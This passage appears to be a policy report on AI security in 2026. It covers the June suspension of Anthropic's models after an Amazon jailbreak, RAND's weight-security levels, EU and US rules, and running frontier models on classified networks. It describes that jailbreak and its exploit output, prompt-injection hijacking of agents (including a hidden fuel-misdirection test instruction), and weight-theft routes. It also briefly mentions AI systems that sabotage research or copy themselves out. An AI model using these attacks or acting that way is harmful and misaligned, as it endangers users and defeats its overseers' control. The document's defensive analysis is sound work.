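The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. It did not say how many had been repaired, which would be a better measure of success than how many had been found.

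Of the four deadlines below, the administration met one and said that it had met another.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| Voluntary framework | 1 August | An official declared it complete on time, but the text is secret |
| Classified benchmark | 1 August | No public confirmation |

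K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives the date of the Gold Eagle announcement. The Treasury may have formed the clearinghouse before the White House announced it, so the 12-day delay is uncertain.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

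At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own employees, from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls to impose the ban.

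The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such "is-informed" letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security. The connection between a problem with finding software flaws and weapons of mass destruction is also hard to see from outside, so the department may have relied on another ground.

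The bureau that administers export controls had focused its AI work mainly on chips and the machines that make them, according to Horizon. It probably needed another agency's help to judge a jailbreak, but the public record does not show whose advice it took before the directive went out.

The security concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could use jailbreaks to misuse the models.

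Anthropic complied but disputed the decision the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The US government, AISI and others had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

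Anthropic later tested how much the Amazon method helped an attacker. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker could have done everything in the Amazon report without Fable 5.

### Was the suspension justified?

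The government has never published its full argument, but there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and what Anthropic called the best model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and researchers got around them within three days of its release. On 12 June officials could not know whether the method would stop at routine code review or lead to something broader, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Officials could also lift a suspension later, but could not undo a successful attack on a power grid.

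Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the best public evidence against the suspension. Anyone with the Amazon report could easily repeat the test by giving the same code to the other models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers had already shown. To rule out a broader danger, testers had to try to extend the method to harder and more harmful tasks.

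A pause of a few days for that work would have been easy to defend, but the suspension is harder to justify because it also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to protect systems. Their version already had fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was little evidence about the risk of letting them keep it. The government may have been worried about foreign partners, but it has not explained this.

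Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic for other reasons. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models, and Bove mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But OpenAI also faced pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That was a milder measure, and neither company's case establishes what motivated the directive.

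On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

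Beyond the repair, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the testers, provide computing power and quickly report serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The new filter, the CAISI tests and the promises may all have contributed to the decision, but no published document shows how much each counted. Anthropic had in practice needed the government's approval to sell a model, less than a month after an order that ruled out using its scheme to create mandatory licensing.

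Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on added ability and breadth, even though the prompt seems to have been simple. Such a scale would have given both sides shared terms for discussing severity in June, but officials would still have had to decide which rating justifies switching off a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

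### What a score leaves out

Suppose Heron completes a difficult cyber range in nine of ten attempts. This is strong evidence of what it can do, but officials also need to know who would use it and what those people can do already. A criminal gang that has an open-weight model almost as good as Heron would gain little from it, so a ban would barely hinder the gang. It would gain a great deal if its current model were two years old. Intelligence analysts and police know more about the likely users and their current abilities than the people who run the tests do.

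Officials also need to know how fast defenders can repair their systems. Suppose trusted partners find a flaw on the day they receive Heron. Attackers can then use the flaw for about

r − h − a days,

where r is the time until an organisation has installed the repair, h is the partners' head start over the attackers and a is the time attackers need to build a working attack. If the result is negative, the repair arrives in time. With a head start of 30 days and attackers who need two, a cloud company that installs the repair after 10 days is safe with 22 days to spare. A hospital that takes 90 days is exposed for 58. Heron's score is the same for both, and a still better score could only shorten the two days that attackers need. The hospital would gain much more from faster repairs.

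A longer head start would also help the hospital, but delay has drawbacks. During the June suspension, Glasswing's partners went at least two weeks without Mythos 5, while attackers could still use every other model they had. Any flaws the partners would have found in that time stayed open longer. Anthropic's statements contain no estimate of how many there were, and the government has published none.

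Officials made another judgement of this kind in December, about AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. After the meeting on 3 December, the White House repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", Reuters reported. Mathematicians can check whether a discovery is correct, but judging whether the threat is immediate or widespread also requires knowing which systems use the affected methods, how long it would take to replace them and who could attack them in the meantime.

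## What security rules should AI developers have to meet?

Developers should have to protect their most capable models against a specified kind of attacker, and someone outside the company should check that the protection works. Most official rules require only suitable precautions, without specifying whether those must keep out an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Any agreement a government negotiates over who may use a model will achieve little if a thief already has the weights.

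Most discussions of the subject use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The study covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage or jailbreaks. By the time it was published, at least one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

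### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. An attacker can run malicious code on the company's machines, steal a password, or find a forgotten copy that nobody protected. An attacker can also tamper with a supplier's software, walk into the building, or bribe an employee. A few methods are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

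The study also sorts attackers into five classes:

- amateurs
- professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easiest
- crime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- leading state agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year
- the same agencies in the handful of operations to which they give top priority

The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND used the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A defence against a route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. For example, if criminals scored 1 on a kind of eavesdropping and state agencies scored 3, the defence against it first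 appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states.

These scores are opinions from 2024, and the experts agreed much less about states than about ordinary criminals. RAND warned that the scores might change, and they probably have. AISI has now watched models break into a carefully secured network in less than a day, so a criminal gang with such a model may belong in a higher class than it did in 2024. A rule that copied RAND's list of measures would miss this. Naming the attacker instead would let the measures change without rewriting the rule.

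### One engineer and five levels

Suppose the weights of Heron, the hypothetical model from the pre-release scheme, take up two terabytes on servers in a data centre, and a criminal gang offers a million dollars to an engineer who works with the weights every day.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for the stored weights | What the engineer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, logs, multifactor login, encryption where practical | Copy the files with an ordinary login |
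| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, monitoring of copies | Copy the files, but leave a clearer trail |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | Look for an accomplice or a flaw in the software |
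| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while in use | Try to smuggle the weights out slowly without setting off an alarm |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, exceptionally trusted suppliers | Very little without a major state's help |

Encryption doesn't stop an engineer from stealing model weights if their job requires the decrypted weights. The step from RAND's security level 2 (SL2) to SL3 is important because RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it counted them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

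The speed limit at SL4 works because weights are so large. Stealing them over the network takes at least

t = S / r,

where S is their size and r is the fastest rate at which the hardware lets data out. With two terabytes and a limit of one megabyte a second, the theft would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because at roughly four bytes per token a megabyte a second is enough for 250,000 tokens of text. A service that needs ten times as much output through the same exit would cut the thief's time to a little over two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

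The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed more deeply about the top two security levels. A few believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

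It isn't clear which level the companies have reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that none of them met SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put the leading developers at roughly SL3. They may have improved in between. But in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of a project on the highest level said that nobody states this information publicly, so outsiders can only estimate.

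### Why can't a company just buy SL5?

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve because no combination of existing products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators among the participants.

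The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take longest to prepare. It is designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To meet it, Heron's developer would have to keep the weights in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave would sit in a single building and run only code the company had tested and signed. The building would follow US government standards for rooms holding secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Staff would carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

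A rich company could hire guards within a month, but it couldn't order AI chips with all the protections in the draft, because Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips lack some of them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attack. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, and a customer can influence those features only before the design is final.

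More money would let the company build, recruit and negotiate with suppliers at the same time, but it would still have to wait for the slowest task. If the building took two years and the chips took four, a company that started only when it felt threatened would be exposed for four years. The task force therefore wants companies to prepare the slow parts now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

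The draft has five tiers of staff vetting, and for the top two the employer interviews the candidate and people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough against a foreign state. They also know of no reliable way to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks.

The draft has no measures specifically against an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, though many of the barriers against spies would also hinder it. After the incidents of July 2026, the next version should probably add some. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft. They know what is practical, but they also have an interest in a standard their own companies can meet.

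### Secrets that fit into a conversation

A developer that fully protects its weights could still lose the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted RAND's scheme to research secrets, such as better training methods, and identified 44 routes of attack. Limiting the rate of outgoing data is useless against most of these, since an employee can give away a valuable idea in a few lines of code or a short conversation. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

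Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up the secrets so that few people know a whole method. At the lower levels, this mostly extends what well-run companies already do. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated offices and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Lawmakers have good reason to start with protecting the weights, because a legal duty to go that far on secrets would affect researchers' personal lives as well as how they store files.

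### From expert advice to official texts

British and American agencies began with advice. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA, with agencies from 16 other countries, published guidelines for secure AI system development. They recommend that developers work out who might attack them, protect their models and data, check their suppliers and prepare for incidents. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and its partners added guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It recommends hardening the software used to access model weights and isolating the weights' storage, measures that RAND puts at SL3 and SL4.

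The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from training staff to disposing of old models and data safely. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that spring and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is not legally binding, but a hospital buying an AI system can require it in the contract.

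NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies use. In August 2025, NIST set out plans for AI "overlays", which pick the relevant controls and adapt them to particular uses. One planned overlay is for AI developers. The SL5 draft is also an overlay on this catalogue, so a company that already uses the controls can see what it would have to add.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must also test their models by attacking them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

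Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code requires each company to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. That standard is close to SL3. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the law another way.

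California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", but the company chooses the level of protection. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model.

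| Text | Whom it binds | Attacker it names | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Nobody | None; developers assess their own threats | Nobody by law |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody by law | None; developers assess their own threats | Customers, if the contract lets them |
| NIST's AI overlays | No private developer by law | Depends on the use | The organisation using them, or its auditor |
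| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | None | The EU AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Its signatories | At least insiders and outsiders without state backing | The EU AI Office |
| California's law | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Anyone inside or outside, at no stated level of skill | The attorney general, who can sue |
| New York's law | Large developers, from 2027 | Much as in California | The attorney general and a new state office |

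The rules also differ on when developers must report a theft. Signatories of the EU code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, the duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft results in death or injury. If the bribed engineer sold Heron's weights, the developer would not have to report it to the state under that clause until someone was hurt or killed, when it would be too late to warn the people at risk.

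### The Commission's letters

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

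Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor them after release. The other, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but linked that number to safety and security. It is therefore unclear how many developers had to explain their security.

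A request doesn't mean the Commission suspects a company of breaking the law, though a company that sends a misleading reply risks a fine. If the replies aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, and it is building secure environments for its own tests. Those environments will need the same protection as any other testing body's.

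The letters are a reasonable start, but a developer can answer a question about insiders by sending its policy on them. To learn whether the engineer could copy Heron, someone has to try it with the engineer's login. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This channel may be more useful than the questionnaire, because employees know which rules their colleagues ignore.

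### What the NSA offers

The United States has no comparable federal duty and offers developers help instead. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days from 5 June to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may cover joint red-team exercises, staff vetting, data-centre security, threat intelligence, protection against malicious distillation, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

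Companies can't buy some of this help. Heron's developer could hire an excellent private red team, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know that the gang courting its engineer works for a foreign government. The offer to help with vetting also answers part of the question Thiergart and colleagues left open.

The memorandum is a weak security rule, though, because it sets no level of security that companies must reach, and they can legally decline the help. Careless developers are probably also less likely to ask the NSA for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a firmer rule that would require companies to tell the government how they protect their weights. The requirements would become stricter as models became more dangerous, and intelligence agencies would help with the highest security levels.

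### Four tests for a sensible rule

A reader can judge any proposed security rule by asking four questions:

- Which attacker is it meant to stop?
- Would the required measure stop that attacker?
- How could an outsider check that the measure works?
- Is the cost in proportion to the harm it prevents?

"Developers shall take appropriate steps to secure model weights" fails the first question because it doesn't specify an attacker, and the other three can't be answered without one. A better rule would require developers to ensure that no single employee can copy the weights of a highly capable model out of the data centre, and to have an outside team try to do so twice a year with an employee's login. This rule specifies both the attacker and a test. Requiring a second person's approval would stop the engineer unless the gang bribed both of them.

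The fourth question calls for an estimate. A measure is worth its yearly cost c if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a theft in a year without and with the measure, and L is the harm a theft would do. Suppose the approvals and tests cost $2 million a year and cut the chance of theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would cost the company $80 million, the measure saves it an average of $1.6 million a year, and the company has no financial reason to adopt it. If criminals would also use the stolen model to do $1 billion of damage to other people, the measure is worth $21.6 million a year to society as a whole.

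This gap is a good reason to have a rule at all. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, makes a related argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that market forces alone won't protect AI systems well enough. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the formula can't settle how strict the rule should be. But it shows that the rule should depend on the model, because for a weak model L is small and basic precautions are enough.

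SL3 looks like a sensible minimum today for a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. RAND's experts agreed on the general shape of the level, though they differed over details, and it is the lowest level designed to stop the engineer. The leading companies either meet it already or should be able to soon. Requiring SL5 now would be pointless, since nobody could comply. Lawmakers could instead require a dated plan for the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips. RAND gives similar advice to companies that need to move up several levels within a few years.

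### Would strict rules backfire?

Some security professionals fear that a detailed rule would become a box-ticking exercise. RAND shared this worry and warned that its security levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. But very flexible frameworks let each company decide for itself what good security means. The best remedy is to test whether a company's security works instead of reviewing its documents. From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for well-funded outside red-teamers who can see the company's designs and code and also play the part of insiders. A company can prepare for such a test only by making theft harder. A failed test gives the company specific problems to fix, though passing doesn't prove that the weights are safe.

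Security rules slow research, and the slowdown increases steeply at the top levels. Under the SL5 draft, even scientists who study a model's inner workings to make it safer would have to work inside the enclave with approved code. Such restrictions could delay a company by months while a less careful rival overtook it. Well-designed software can reduce the delay, because most researchers can use a model or run experiments on it without having a copy of its files. Applying the rule to every leading developer would also remove some of the advantage of being careless, though it wouldn't bind developers in countries without such a rule.

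Supporters of open-weight models complain instead that a developer planning to publish its weights gains nothing from guarding them against theft, except in the months before release. RAND accepted this and excluded published models from its scheme. The EU code largely does the same. Its security commitment ends when a developer publishes the weights, and it exempts models less capable than one already available for download. Developers of systemic-risk models must still meet the Act's other safety duties even if they use an open licence, as Arab 48 notes.

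However the rules are drafted, strict security requirements will conflict with open release. If a government decides that a model is so dangerous that criminals must not steal it, it can hardly let the developer publish it a month later. The threshold for strict security would therefore also limit open release. Lawmakers should debate that limit openly, with evidence about what the model adds to models that are already public, instead of letting it follow unnoticed from a rule about theft.

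Companies can also use security as an excuse for secrecy. They have good reason not to publish the layout of their defences, since it could help a thief. California lets developers black out parts of their published frameworks to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Commission has not even named the companies it questioned. A developer could safely publish which attackers it defends against, who last tested its defences and when, and whether it has fixed the serious faults the testers found. An inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see the rest.

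## What changes when a government runs or builds its own AI?

A government that runs an AI model on its own machines takes over security work that the developer would otherwise do. If it trains the model itself, it has to do nearly all of that work and also test its own product. The US government mostly uses models that companies built, but it is moving more of them onto its own networks, including some classified networks.

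### Who has to secure what?

| Arrangement | What the company secures | What the government secures |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access to a company's service | The weights, the servers, the filters and the separation between customers | Staff accounts, the information staff enter and anything an agent can reach |
| Running a company's model on a classified network | The model until delivery, and each update | Its copy of the weights, the network, the users and the logs |
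| Adapting a model with secret data | The original model | The secret training data and the adapted weights, as well as the network and its users |
| Training a model from scratch | Chips and other supplies | Everything else, from research secrets to the finished weights |

An agency that buys access to a model has the least work to do and the least control. In August 2026, agencies could start using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. Kelley (2026) noted in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had been involved in an autonomous attack only weeks earlier. The agency can't repair such a model and can only decide which files staff may upload and what an AI agent may do with them.

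Once a copy of a company's model weights is on a classified network, a spy can steal it from the government. The company usually can't see what people ask the model there, so it can't notice misuse or ban an account. The government has to monitor for misuse itself.

Adapting a model means training it further, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. If analysts train one on reports that name informants, a user without the right clearance might extract a name with a well-chosen question. The adapted weights are therefore as secret as the reports, so the agency can't send them back to the developer for repair. It is often safer to leave the weights unchanged and let the model look up only the documents that the user is allowed to read.

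Secret data is becoming easier to use for running or building AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, gave its components 30 days to submit catalogues of their data, including intelligence data, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He called data hoarding a national security risk. But if several agencies train models on a shared dataset, an enemy who tampers with it can affect all of those models.

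### Frontier models on secret networks

The Energy Department's national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. Some run supercomputers that are among the world's most powerful, and the three nuclear weapons laboratories already had classified facilities. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, its flagship programme for using AI in science. President Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the Energy Secretary to use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions too, partly with private companies. Staff will probably have to keep the two kinds of work separate, because weapons scientists can't share data and models the way civilian scientists want to.

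The Pentagon started with unclassified work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which first offered Google's Gemini. The platform handles data up to Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's standard for sensitive but unclassified information. IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official name for the most classified systems. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), GenAI.mil had attracted more than 1.7 million users by 31 August, when ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok became available on it.

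In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified IL6 and IL7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. An agreement doesn't mean a model is running. Some companies were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026), and DefenseScoop could not establish which had full authorisation, as reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Officials also planned to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026). At the end of August, Military Times still described it as a platform for unclassified work.

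Anthropic was not on the list, although its Claude models had reached the Pentagon's classified networks before the others, through software from the contractor Palantir. After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

The NSA and Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, have a joint task force studying how commercial AI models could run safely on the government's most secret systems. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico.

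Those networks may be easier to attack than their classification suggests. At a Senate hearing in June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model identified weaknesses in secure government systems during a test. Even that account should worry the task force, because an agent that the government installs on a network already has the foothold that AISI gives an attacker in its ranges, so whoever hijacks the agent does not need to break in.

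### What the June memorandum requires

NSPM-11 makes commercial or open-source AI the normal choice for national security agencies, but they may develop their own when a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. One clear advantage of open-weight models is that nobody can withdraw a copy an agency already holds. But according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the White House told developers in August that these models fall outside the voluntary pre-release scheme. An agency that adopts one may therefore have to arrange all the testing itself.

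A White House memorandum gave the NSA director, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The strategy must include baseline security practices for all agencies that do national security work. These agencies need a common baseline because the memorandum also requires them to exchange data and models, and a thief will target the copy held by the agency with the weakest security.

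A plan for computing power, due a month earlier, was supposed to include new high-security sites that can run AI at scale and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for national security uses. The memorandum doesn't describe the range. A useful one would imitate a classified network but contain only invented secrets, so testers could let a hijacked agent cause as much damage as it can.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

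Requiring an agency's approval before a developer changes an AI system protects a commander from losing a tool in the middle of an operation. But the requirement also applies to security repairs, such as fixing a jailbreak. If approval takes a month, attackers have another month to use a weakness that the developer has already fixed for everyone else, so agencies need a faster route for security repairs.

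The rule also can't protect agencies from restrictions imposed by their own government. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The affected staff would have needed a second model that was already approved and ready to use.

### What Congress wrote into law

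Congress had ordered security rules for military AI six months before the memorandum, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the threats that the policy must address:

- malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model
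- tampering with the model
- data leakage
- prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking
- extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it
- jailbreaks
- attacks through suppliers

The policy also has to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well its practices work, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission. That part could be the most revealing, because no approval process protects data that a soldier pastes into an unapproved chatbot.

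AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would do. For the most capable systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. The protected technology includes weights, training data, methods and the software for evaluating a model, so contractors must secure a model's tests as well as the model itself.

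The Pentagon has to write these requirements into its purchasing rules. They would also become part of CMMC, the certification scheme for defence contractors that handle certain regulated data, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. However, section 1513 sets a deadline only for a progress report, not for the framework. Under the section, the Pentagon must also weigh better security against the harm of slowing AI down. The purchasing rules bind only contractors, so if the Pentagon trained a model with its own staff, only its internal rules would apply, and it would be checking its own compliance.

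In June the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for approving and deploying models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

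### Approving one system

Suppose an army logistics office wants to run the hypothetical Heron on a secret network, as an agent that reads supply reports and drafts transport orders. A senior official must first grant an authority to operate, a formal decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The official depends on security specialists to find out what that risk is.

The specialists first define the system's boundary, which should contain everything the approval will cover, including the weights, the scaffolding, the document store, the administrators' accounts, the logs and the update channel. Anything they forget goes untested. If someone later connects the agent to an email server, the approval no longer covers the whole system.

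Then they assess the supply chain. They compare the delivered weights with a digital fingerprint from the developer, open the file on an isolated machine in case it contains malicious code, and find out who supplied the other software and the chips. These checks can show that the file is the one the developer sent, but they can't rule out poisoned training data, which is one reason to limit what the agent can do.

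Specialists can test for data leakage by planting an invented secret in one unit's folder and trying to retrieve it through another unit's account. They can test for hijacking by hiding an instruction in a supply report, such as an order to send all the fuel to the wrong base. A network without internet access makes theft harder, but a hijacked agent could still misdirect supplies or pass secrets to users who lack clearance. Specialists also have to invent attacks for this particular agent, because CAISI found that testing with ready-made ones can badly understate the risk.

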